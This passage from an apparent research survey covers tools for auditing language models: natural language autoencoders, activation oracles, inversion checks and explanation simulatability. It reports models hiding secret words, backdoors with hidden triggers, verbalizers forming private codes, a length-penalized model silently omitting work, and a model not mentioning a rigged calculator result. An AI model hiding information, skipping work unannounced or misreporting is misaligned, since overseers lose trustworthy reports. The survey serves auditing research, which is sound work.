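
where *r* is the reward for reconstructing the activation *h* from the explanation *z*, |*z*| is the number of tokens in *z*, and λ is the price of a token. The penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to its warm start still applies.

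A sentence that doesn't help the reconstructor now lowers the total reward by λ times its length, and a useful one has to improve *r* by more than that to raise the total. How large an improvement this is depends on the scale of *r*, which differs between implementations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the reconstruction error, although they now suspect that dropping the logarithm gives better writing. ceselder used the negative error itself in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*. In that run, the reward was −0.210 at an FVE of 53.0% and −0.109 at 75.6%, so it rose by about 0.0045 for each percentage point of FVE.

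In June 2026, syvb released several NLAs for Qwen3 8B, trained with different values of λ, in *NLA length penalty*. The training code, which ceselder describes in *nanonla-l24-av-qwen3-8b*, reads the scale of the error from each run's settings file, so the same λ can penalize length lightly in one run and heavily in another. The table shows the penalty for a 20-token sentence on both scales, using ceselder's conversion for the plain error and a starting FVE of 0.7 for the logarithm. The last column compares the results for Qwen3 8B with those for no length penalty.

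| λ | Cost of the sentence | FVE points it must add (plain error) | FVE points it must add (logarithm) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 28% fewer tokens, FVE up 0.007 |
| 0.002 | 0.04 | 9 | 1.2 | About 40% fewer tokens, FVE down 0.015 |
| 0.03 | 0.6 | 134 (impossible) | 14 | A few words, mostly the end of the input text |

On the logarithmic scale, the FVE a sentence must add to offset its length penalty also falls as reconstruction improves, so a penalty that is strict early in training becomes more lenient later. At an FVE of 0.4, the sentence in the middle row would have to add 2.4 points instead of 1.2.

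The small penalties removed more than a quarter of the text with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. A gain of 0.007 is too small to show that brevity helps, but much of what the verbalizer had been writing was unnecessary for reconstruction. Ordinary NLA training does little to encourage shorter explanations. It doesn't penalize extra words, and the verbalizer learned from summaries of a certain length during the warm start, so writing shorter ones moves it away from its starting point.

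The experiment doesn't show whether explanations got shorter by leaving claims out or by making the same claims in fewer words. The runs lasted only 250 steps, and with small penalties the explanations were still getting shorter at the end. By mistake, the reconstructor didn't learn during these runs, so only the verbalizer changed. Repeating two of the penalties with the mistake corrected gave similar results. Nobody systematically checked the shorter explanations for hidden codes, which a strong length penalty might encourage.

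In any case, explanations that are 40% shorter would let an auditor cover considerably more of a long transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### False claims can be worth their price

Penalizing length is meant to improve faithfulness by removing unsupported claims, on the assumption that the reconstructor can do without them. This is almost certainly true of claims that never vary, such as the sentence about Carthage. But for the ordinary NLA in the same study, which had equally little space, a smaller share of its claims were true after training than before. The limited space removed claims that were useless to the reconstructor, whether they were true or false.

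*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* examines which words the reconstructor uses. Its NLA for Qwen3.6 27B wrote many names, numbers and quotations, but the input text supported only about one in ten of them. Replacing these specifics with others of the same kind, such as Bing Maps with Stripe Payment, lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, compared with 0.072 for rewriting the topic and style while keeping the specifics. On Anthropic's public NLAs, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103, respectively.

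A swap may exaggerate how much the original words contributed, because the new name pulls the reconstruction toward something else, whereas a deletion would only remove information. But both kinds of rewriting have this defect, so the comparison between them is still valid. A wrong name can also carry information. If the text is about one software company and the explanation names another, that name indicates to the reconstructor, in very few tokens, roughly what kind of company the text is about.

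This is compatible with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion test, in which true claims mattered more to the reconstruction than false ones. True claims can help more on average even if specific claims, most of which are false, help more than general ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the NLA of Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. If names help the reconstruction most per token, a length penalty could remove the themes first, making the explanation shorter but less accurate.

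A penalty on falsehood deals with this more directly. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* adds a reward for the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also appear in the input text. After 800 more training steps, that share rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. So true names worked at least as well as false ones for reconstructing the activation, but the original reward didn't favor them. However, a verbalizer can earn the new reward simply by quoting the input.

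### What an auditor would miss

A length penalty can also remove true claims that matter. The reconstruction error weights each part of the activation by its size, and a suspicion of being tested may be a small part. Suppose that naming the last word of the input adds 30 points of FVE, describing the topic adds 10, and mentioning the suspicion adds half a point. On the logarithmic scale, with λ at 0.002 and an FVE of 0.7, the penalty for a 20-token sentence about the suspicion would be more than twice the reward it adds, so the verbalizer would learn to drop it. An auditor would rather lose the other two claims, because the last word and the topic can be read from the input.

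The numbers are invented, but the outcome at λ = 0.03 is what one would expect if they were roughly right. With room for only a few words, the verbalizer repeated the end of the input and occasionally wrote nothing. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* also cites Anthropic research finding that the part of a model's activations that the model can put into words accounts for only 6% to 7% of their squared size, so most of what the reconstructor has to get right is something the model can't put into words.

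A penalty of this kind at least lets the verbalizer use more tokens on an activation that needs them, which a fixed limit prevents. Another option is to sort the content instead of removing it. *NLA v3*, a demonstration for Qwen2.5 7B, comes from training that cut explanations off at a random point between 1 and 120 tokens. The reconstructor received only the text before the cutoff, so the verbalizer learned to put the most useful lines first. The demonstration shows how much FVE each further line adds. An auditor can then skip past the lines that mostly identify the input. But the order still reflects usefulness to the reconstructor, so a suspicion that adds only half a point of FVE may come last or not appear at all.

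### Length penalties on a model's own reasoning

AI companies have a separate reason to penalize length, because models that reason in writing before they answer are expensive to run. In tests on small models, the penalty made this reasoning more faithful, even though a model under pressure to be brief could leave out its real reasons.

In these tests, Qwen3 4B practiced on math problems with the reward

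accuracy × (1 − α·σ(*z*)),

where *z* says how long a correct answer is compared with the model's other correct answers to the same problem, in standard deviations, and σ turns this into a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.4, a wrong answer earns nothing, a correct answer of average length earns 0.8, and a very short correct answer earns nearly 1.

The faithfulness test used a different set of questions, which were multiple-choice. The model answered them with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors one of the options. When the hint changed the model's answer, its reasoning counted as faithful if it cited the hint as a reason for the answer. Models trained with the length penalty gave faithful reasoning more often, and the more the penalty had shortened their math answers, the larger the improvement. The same happened with two other models, of 7 and 8 billion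 parameters. The penalized models were also more likely to acknowledge the hint's influence when asked about it afterwards.

An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, reported that length penalties make models less faithful. It measured faithfulness by searching the reasoning for words like "Stanford" and "professor", which counts a model as faithful even if it mentions the professor, says it will think for itself, and then chooses the professor's answer. Under the stricter definition, that paper's models also became more faithful as the penalty increased.

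Nobody has explained the effect. A model that keeps its answers short might cite the professor more often because doing so probably takes fewer words than inventing an independent argument for the professor's answer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because about 59% of the improvement in the most heavily penalized version of Qwen3 4B remained after controlling for answer length.

Applying this result to NLAs would be a mistake. Written reasoning helps produce the answer, so a model that omits a necessary step may get the problem wrong and lose its whole reward. An NLA's explanation plays no part in what the predictor does, so a verbalizer that omits a detail loses only what that detail would have added to the reconstruction.

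The same training also taught the model to skip work without mentioning it. Given a long text with one spelling mistake, Qwen3 4B counted the mistakes correctly 94% of the time before training and 84% after. In half of the failures, it had judged whole paragraphs instead of checking each word. In two programming tasks that asked for a complete rewritten file, a more heavily penalized version often stopped copying partway through and left out functions that needed no changes. When the later functions did need changes, it included them. Another language model read the reasoning in these two tasks and could not tell that the model would leave anything out.

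## Checking whether a description comes from the model's internal state or from its input

A predictor's activations usually contain enough information to recover much of the text it has read. A reporter can therefore reconstruct that text, reason about it as any reader would, and give a true answer without describing anything the predictor did. Researchers call this *text inversion*. The SmartVault's human simulator works the same way. An auditor who already has the text learns nothing from such an answer, and is misled whenever the predictor interpreted the text differently from an ordinary reader.

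### Training a model to answer questions about activations

An NLA describes an activation without being given a question, but other reporters answer specific questions. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained one on conversations that begin with an instruction, such as "Be a pirate", followed by an ordinary message, such as "What color is the sky?" They recorded the activations of the predictor, Llama 3 8B, as it read both. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote questions about the instruction and their answers, such as that the model's goal is to sail the Seven Seas. The researchers then gave a copy of the predictor the activations in place of words, followed by a question, and trained it to produce the answer. The full dataset has 16,732 examples.

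If the reporter received the activations at the words "Be a pirate", it could read the instruction directly from them. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes supply only the activations at the later words, which still contain some information about the instruction because the predictor attends to it. This makes that shortcut harder. However, the answers still come from another model that was given the instruction without the activations, so they describe what a well-informed reader would expect the predictor to be doing.

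Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, scaled this up to about a million examples. An *activation oracle* is a copy of the predictor trained on the LatentQA data, on yes-or-no questions about texts, and on predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. To insert an activation *v*, they add it to the oracle's own activation *h* at a placeholder word, after the second layer, scaled to the same length:

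*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an oracle could name a secret word that copies of the predictor had been fine-tuned to hint at without saying. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though it had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. They also found that oracles often guess wrongly, and answer even with little evidence, because they are not trained to express uncertainty.

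Word prediction makes up about 60% of the training examples, so oracles train heavily on text inversion. In an extreme case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained reporters on two or three million examples of reproducing the preceding text before teaching them to answer questions. On one test, these reporters produced attempted reconstructions of the text instead of answering the question.

The question itself can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian can give a plausible guess without using the activation, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian wasn't prompted to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an oracle answers "yes" in 90% of cases where the model thinks the user is Russian and in 60% of cases where it doesn't. A "yes" then multiplies the odds that the model thinks the user is Russian by only 1.5. If an NLA mentions Russian in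 30% of cases where the model thinks so and in 1% of the others, a mention multiplies those odds by 30, even though the NLA misses most of the true cases.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that simple rewordings of a question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10% either way. When they asked one oracle why a model had responded the way it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle produced an unrelated, made-up reason about a brand name being memorable.

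### What the text alone can answer

A simple check is to give the question and the original text to a model that has no access to the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using a task that earlier papers had used as evidence that methods for describing activations work. The task asks for facts about something in the text, such as the currency of a country it mentions. They averaged accuracy over six kinds of fact.

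| Reporter | What it receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on LatentQA | Activations of the whole text | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes (no training) | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary copy of the predictor | The text itself | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The activations gave no advantage on average. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from Llama's activations, and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstructions. The copy's accuracy also averaged 0.64. A reporter could therefore have reached the published scores just by reconstructing the text and answering from it. The LatentQA reporter may work differently, but results on this task can't show whether it does.

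They also trained Ministral to read Llama's activations. Its accuracy on the six kinds of fact ranged from 0 to 0.20, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 for a copy of Llama. Ministral failed even at facts it could have answered from the text, so it probably never learned to read Llama's activations at all. The gap therefore doesn't show that only a copy of the predictor can interpret its activations.

A better test uses facts that only the predictor was trained on. Li and colleagues fine-tuned predictors on biographies of invented people, gave them texts containing one of those people's names, and asked the reporter about that person. In one version of the dataset, the attributes fit the names, so someone with a Spanish name probably comes from a Spanish-speaking country. A second version shuffles the attributes among the people, and a third invents the attributes as well as the people.

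| Country of origin | Text only | Reporter trained on LatentQA |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Invented attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With invented attributes, the reporter scored zero on all six questions, including favorite food and favorite sport. When it read the activations of a predictor trained on the shuffled biographies, its answers matched the unshuffled biographies better than the shuffled ones, because it was guessing from the name, as a person might.

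The opposite error also occurred when a reporter that had learned about the invented people read a predictor that had not. The reporter gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, though a faithful reporter would have scored zero. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since the reporter had learned at most ten possible answers to each question, but none could have come from the predictor.

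The zeros are harder to interpret. To name an invented food, a reporter has to spell out a word it has never seen. The predictor also may not have retrieved the fact yet when the researchers recorded its activations. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version, with real attributes assigned at random, and gave the oracle activations from "My name is" followed by the person's name. Accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained oracle to about 14% for a fully trained one on the open models, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The fine-tuned open models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so their activations may have held the facts only weakly.

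### The same words in different circumstances

Researchers can also give an oracle the same words to interpret while changing the text before them. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave Qwen3 32B pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They chose 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning on the complete problems, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted the same phrases into its reasoning on the incomplete ones. The oracle read only the activations at these phrases.

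The oracle reported missing information for 59% of the phrases when the problem was complete and 57% when it was incomplete, with the same result in both cases for 53 of the 54 phrases. It never identified what was missing. In another test, which used the oracle to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem just before the model wrote it, the oracle predicted "10" or "12" for problems with answers as different as 138 and −8,369.

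Jakkli and colleagues also changed why a model was about to reconsider its work, while keeping the words at that point the same. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but in all 8 it repeated a keyword from the text just before that point.

An oracle may also answer from its own knowledge. When asked whether Qwen was concealing something about the Tiananmen protests, an oracle trained from Qwen said yes in two of three trials with activations and in all three without them. Even with so few trials, this result shows why researchers should run an oracle without activations before concluding that it reads them. The later conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, proposes this as a standard check, along with tasks that text inversion can't solve.

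Some of the poor results have causes other than a failure to read activations. For example, the model may not have been representing the missing fact while it wrote a neutral phrase. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, also found that Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. When an oracle had to detect that a model was giving in to a user's opinion, its accuracy was 0.50, but ranking the cases by how strongly the oracle leaned toward "Yes" gave an AUROC of 0.83. They think this tendency explains most of Jakkli and colleagues' near-chance result on a similar task. That explanation seems incomplete, because Jakkli and colleagues' own AUROC was at most about 0.60.

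Bauer and colleagues also improved their training questions by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. It chose questions that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. This change alone raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435.

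Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree reduces false claims. On models hiding a secret word, the oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time. Requiring at least eight of ten samples to agree left only 19.4% of the cases, but 94.3% of those answers were right. Agreement is weaker evidence when the oracle often defaults to one guess, as it did with "10".

An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also only weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in the activations from an oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that miss particular concepts.

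### The same text in different models

The most convincing control keeps the whole text fixed and changes the predictor. Let *h*_A(*x*) and *h*_B(*x*) be the activations of two predictors, A and B, that read the same text *x*, and let *R* be the reporter. If *R* only recovers the text and adds its own knowledge, then apart from noise

*R*(*h*_A(*x*)) = *R*(*h*_B(*x*)),

because the text and the reporter are the same in both cases. If the descriptions differ systematically, and in the way the predictors are known to differ, the information must have come from the activations.

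In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran this test with the public NLAs for four open models. They used three fine-tuned copies of each model, each trained to hint at one word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. All three copies read the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The verbalizers had been trained only on the original models.

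At 12% to 25% of positions in these prompts, the explanation named the word that the copy was hiding, and at no more than 2.8% it named a word that another copy was hiding. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's general knowledge can explain this difference. The verbalizer that named the fictional Oxford study could have memorized it, but these verbalizers could not have memorized which word each copy was hiding.

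Secret words are a favorable case because fine-tuning a model to do one narrow thing can shift its activations in the same direction on almost any input, which makes the change easy to detect. Jakkli and colleagues found that oracles are good at detecting such shifts. When they added a small "pirate" vector to a model's activations, the oracle mentioned the sea, while another language model detected nothing unusual in the model's own text. The secret-word experiment also shows only that a trace of the word was present in the activations, not what the model was doing with it.

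### Checking individual claims

A verbalizer's explanation can draw on the activations and still be partly made up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied these made-up parts, called *confabulations*, by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out each explanation's claims about the text and judge whether they were true.

The NLA's explanations were right more often about themes than about names and details, and even their errors were usually close to the subject. For example, the explanation for a text about Korean historical records included a false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which is a real Korean historical record. In the deletion test, true claims mattered more to reconstruction than false ones on average, but the results for single explanations were too noisy to check a particular claim.

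Checking for repetition was more practical. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. But neighboring activations share much of their content, and the same verbalizer describes all of them, so the repetitions are not independent evidence. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

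These results cover only claims about the input, because a judge can check those. Applying them to claims about the model's thinking assumes that a verbalizer makes similar errors in both. Accuracy about the input can also conflict with faithfulness to the model's internal state. An NLA that merely copied the input would make no false claims about it, while a faithful description of a model that had misread the input would count as a confabulation.

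In one of Anthropic's cases, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that result. A claim that the result was 491 would correctly describe what the model had computed, even though the calculator returned 492. To check the explanations, the researchers traced which internal features influenced the answer. They found one for "ends with 91" that was active while the model read the problem, before the calculator had returned anything.

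### Training the model so that claims can be checked

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested single claims by *flipping* them, for example by changing a date in an explanation to another date. If *r*(*z*) is the reconstruction score of an explanation *z*, and *z*′ is the same explanation with one claim flipped, the claim counts as *grounded* when

*r*(*z*) − *r*(*z*′) > τ,

where τ is a small threshold. The score is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect reconstruction. An NLA for Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.84, but only about 2% of its 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. This is a lower bound, because the test is insensitive. A similar test on a topic known to be in the activation detected it only 28% of the time.

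This can be consistent with the earlier finding that replacing names and numbers made reconstruction much worse. That experiment replaced an explanation's specifics together, whereas Dingeto flipped one claim at a time, and the other details can make up for a single change. Many details also seem to be missing from the activation itself, since linear probes were only about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic.

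Dingeto then trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the NLAs developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. An independently trained reconstructor couldn't decode them. When it was used instead, the share of claims in the affected parts that counted as grounded fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims remained grounded. Swapping the reconstructor therefore tests for codes that survive paraphrase and translation.

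Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims did not make more of them grounded, since it learned to restructure its sentences instead. Dingeto therefore changed the predictor. The method, called RECAP, attaches linear probes to the predictor during training and minimizes

*L*_LM + *w* · *L*_probes,

where *L*_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, *L*_probes measures how badly the probes recover chosen facts, and *w* sets the balance. The predictor thus learns to store those facts where a probe can find them. To rule out a private arrangement between the predictor and its probes, Dingeto evaluated it with new probes trained afterwards.

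On the artificial stories, new NLAs stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, most of the chosen facts were about whether a particular word appeared in the text. New probes detected 64 such words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the method. The text-prediction loss rose by about 0.01 nats, which makes the model about 1% more uncertain about the next word. But a new verbalizer was right about the chosen facts only 44% to 46% of the time, up from close to zero without the method.

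The probes detected false claims more reliably than the verbalizer avoided them. They ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, and with an AUROC of 0.95 after an adversary edited false explanations to improve their reconstruction score. Without RECAP, the AUROCs were 0.82 and 0.51.

This works only for facts that developers choose in advance and can label. If the labels for "the diamond is in the room" come from people who have seen only the footage, the predictor will learn to make those people's conclusions easy to read from its activations. The method also shows only that a fact is available in the activations, not that the predictor uses it.

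### Recovering the text before answering

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) left the predictor unchanged and split the reporter into two models. The first, the inverter, receives a single activation from the end of a text and tries to reconstruct the text without seeing any question. The second answers questions using only the reconstruction. The question therefore can't influence how the inverter reads the activation, and if an answer is wrong, an auditor can check whether the reconstruction already contained the error.

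The inverter first learned by copying source texts. It then wrote eight reconstructions of each text, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. The score combined whether the reconstruction preserved the gist, whether it answered a question about a detail, and how closely its names and numbers matched the original. The table gives results for activations from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Reporter | Gist | Detail |
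|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 |
| LatentQA | 0.422 | 0.527 |
| Best earlier method (UAV) | 0.454 | 0.531 |
| Inverter, copying only | 0.415 | 0.500 |
| Inverter after four rounds of scoring | 0.593 | 0.624 |
| Smaller inverter (Qwen3 4B) after four rounds | 0.625 | 0.623 |

The smaller inverter's results also show that a model from another family can learn to read Llama's activations when an added component converts them into a form it can use. On clinical summaries, the inverter invented patients' names far less often than the question-answering reporters did.

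Qwen3 32B both supplied the training scores and graded the final tests, so part of the gain may come from learning what that model scores highly. The reconstructions also got worse. After four rounds, 28% of the Llama inverter's outputs were at least half repeated four-token sequences, up from 0.6% before the first round.

A more basic limitation is that "faithful" here means faithful to the source text. The method is designed for text inversion and improves it, but even a perfect inverter would write the same text for the copies hiding "moon", "ship" and "snow" given the same input, so an auditor would learn nothing about how they differ. The method reduces false claims about the input, which is useful when the input isn't available, but auditors usually have it.

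### Writing examples instead of descriptions

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to produce example texts instead of descriptions. Given an activation or another vector *v* of the same length, their model (a MAEM, for maximally activating example metamodel) writes a text *x* that should produce a similar activation in the predictor. The reward is

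*s*(*v*, *x*) = max_t cos(*v*, *h*_t(*x*)),

where *h*_t(*x*) is the predictor's activation at token *t* of the text, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. There is no reconstructor to share a code with. Anyone can run the predictor on the text and see how close its activation comes.

A MAEM trained for Qwen3.6 27B was tested on unseen texts, with the average activation subtracted. A single example reached a mean cosine of 0.80, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The best passage from a search through 10 million tokens of web text reached 0.60, and NLA explanations, run through the predictor as texts, reached 0.64 to 0.74.

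They also tested *steering vectors*, which developers add to a model's activations to push it toward some concept. A language model read eight of the MAEM's texts and chose the concept from ten candidates. It chose correctly 95.8% of the time, compared with 92.8% when it read NLA explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. On vectors for personality traits, the NLA did slightly better, with 85.7% compared with the MAEM's 83.7%.

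The NLA was much better than the MAEM at naming unstated intermediate facts. On questions whose answer depends on such a fact, at least one of eight NLA explanations named it 81.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the MAEM's examples. An example may only illustrate a concept that a description can name directly.

This method does not activate every direction. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested 512 directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool meant to find directions that each represent one concept. Eight examples were enough to activate 89% of them, but 6.5% stayed inactive after 64 examples. The examples also tended to resemble one another. Descriptions based on them matched only 38% of the other texts that activated a direction, compared with 71% for descriptions based on web passages.

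Running the predictor confirms that a text produces a similar activation, but not what the activation means. The MAEM might still find odd texts that score well for the wrong reason. If an activation came from a short text, that text gets a perfect score, so the reward encourages text inversion, which means recovering the input. Steering vectors avoid this problem because no single text produced them. Differences between two models' activations on the same text also avoid it.

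De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested such differences on models with a hidden trigger. One model, for example, learned to write "rage, hate, destroy" after a mention of Norway. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's on the same prompts, which should remove most of what comes from the text, and gave the result to the MAEM. The hidden response matched 73% of the MAEM's examples, but only about 20% for models triggered by a three-digit code. At most 2% matched when the examples were scored against another model's hidden response.

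The three methods' scores aren't comparable because each method used different tasks, but the secret words are a common basis for comparing what the methods can reveal.

| Method | What an auditor can check | Could it reveal a secret word that isn't in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP (Dingeto) | A claim, against a separate probe | Only if developers had chosen that word in advance |
| Inverter (Zhao and colleagues) | The reconstruction, against the input | No, if it works as intended |
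| MAEM (De Schamphelaere and colleagues) | An example, by running the predictor on it | Probably, given the difference between the altered and original models |

The last answer requires the original model for comparison. Developers usually have earlier versions of their own models, but an outside auditor may receive only the final one.

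## Testing explanations by predicting behavior on changed inputs

An auditor who can't read a model's activations can still test its explanations by asking it more questions. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and gives the reason that all birds can fly. Anyone who believes this explanation will expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation was misleading about the model, even though the answer about eagles was right.

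*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's output on changed inputs like this one. The reader can be a person or another language model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to measure it for free-form written explanations, and split it into precision and generality.

### Precision and generality

Let *M*(*x*′) be the model's output on a changed input *x*′, and *h*(*x*′) the output a reader infers from the explanation. Some changed inputs have nothing to do with the explanation, so the reader can't infer anything about them. *C* is the set of those that remain. Then

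precision = (1/|*C*|) Σ **1**[*h*(*x*′) = *M*(*x*′)],

where **1**[…] is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and

generality = 1 − the average of α(*x*′, *x*″) over all pairs in *C*,

where α measures how similar two inputs are. The table shows five changed questions for the eagle example, with invented answers.

| Changed question | Answer implied by "all birds can fly" | Model's answer |
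|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can ducks fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can ostriches fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No |
| Can salmon swim? | None | Yes |

The salmon question is not counted, and the reader is right on three of the other four, so precision is 75%. For α, one option Chen and colleagues use is to divide the number of content words two questions share by the number of different content words in the two combined. Any two of the bird questions contain three different content words and share only "fly", so generality is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. An explanation that covered only eagles would settle questions such as "Can bald eagles fly?" and "Can golden eagles fly?", which share two of four words, so its generality would be 0.5.

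The ostrich question counts in the explanation's favor, even though both the explanation and the model's answer are false, because precision measures whether the explanation correctly predicts the model's answers.

### Plausible explanations are no more precise

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and on choosing the better of two replies to a post. The models explained their answers either through step-by-step reasoning beforehand or with a justification afterward. Language models then wrote up to ten changed questions for each explanation. For the yes-or-no task, three people judged what the explanation implied about each changed question. They had to follow the model's claims even when the claims were wrong, and use their own knowledge only to fill gaps.

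Precision on the yes-or-no task was 77% to 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning before the answer was not clearly better than justifying it afterwards. As a check on the method, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

People also rated how plausible each explanation was, based on its facts and logic. Across the four explanations of each question, the average Pearson correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, which is practically zero. For example, GPT-4 said that bacon sandwiches are hard to get in Casablanca because, for religious reasons, people in Morocco seldom eat pork. This explanation is sensible, but when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, GPT-4 said no.

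Developers train models on human approval, but a rater who sees one answer and its explanation can reward the explanation only for sounding right. If sounding right is unrelated to precision, the reward doesn't favor accurate descriptions of the model's own behavior, just as approval of a reporter's answers doesn't favor the direct translator over the human simulator. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on approval may not make explanations more precise.

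The correlation is probably somewhat too low, because each explanation's precision was estimated from only about five or six usable questions. The researchers argue that noise can't explain the whole result, since different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. But they compared explanations from existing models and did not test the effect of training a model on approval.

### Comparing with no explanation at all

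High precision doesn't show that an explanation helped, because people can sometimes predict a model's answer without one. Most would guess, for example, that a model will say sparrows can fly. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared predictions made with several kinds of explanation to predictions made with none.

"ALMANACS: A Simulatability Benchmark for Language Model Explainability" used yes-or-no scenarios on 12 safety-related topics, such as power seeking and flattery, and recorded the answers of two small models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 then saw ten similar scenarios with a model's answers and estimated the probability that the model would say yes to a new one. In some runs, the ten examples came with explanations, which were the model's own rationales, contrasting examples, or lists of influential words found by two methods.

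Mills and colleagues measured error as the KL divergence between the estimated and actual probabilities. Without explanations, the error averaged 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it was 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, and they concluded that no method beat the control on average. GPT-4 could use a good explanation, however. When the researchers replaced the model with a simple formula, a vague description of the formula cut the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16.

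More recent models do better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. The changed questions came from real records that differed in at most two details. The paper's measure is the normalized simulatability gain,

NSG = (*A*_with − *A*_without) / (1 − *A*_without),

where *A* is the reader's accuracy with or without the explanation. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, so the NSG is 30%. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%.

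Differences in subject matter may explain part of the contrast with ALMANACS. NSG averaged 42.8% on diabetes records but 6.0% on moral dilemmas, which are closer to the ALMANACS scenarios. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. Between 5% and 15% of each model's explanations misled all five language models that served as readers.

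People seem to benefit less from explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be chance, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. Language models are also imperfect substitutes for human readers, since the one in this study matched the participants' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

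### Summaries and medical advice

A reader can't predict the exact wording of a summary, so in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into separate points, such as "include the key event" and "mention quotes". A changed news article counts as a test if it contains something for every point, and precision is the share of points that appear in the model's summary of it. For medical questions, the symptoms in the explanation determine whether it applies to a new question, and the reader checks the new answer for the actions the explanation suggests.

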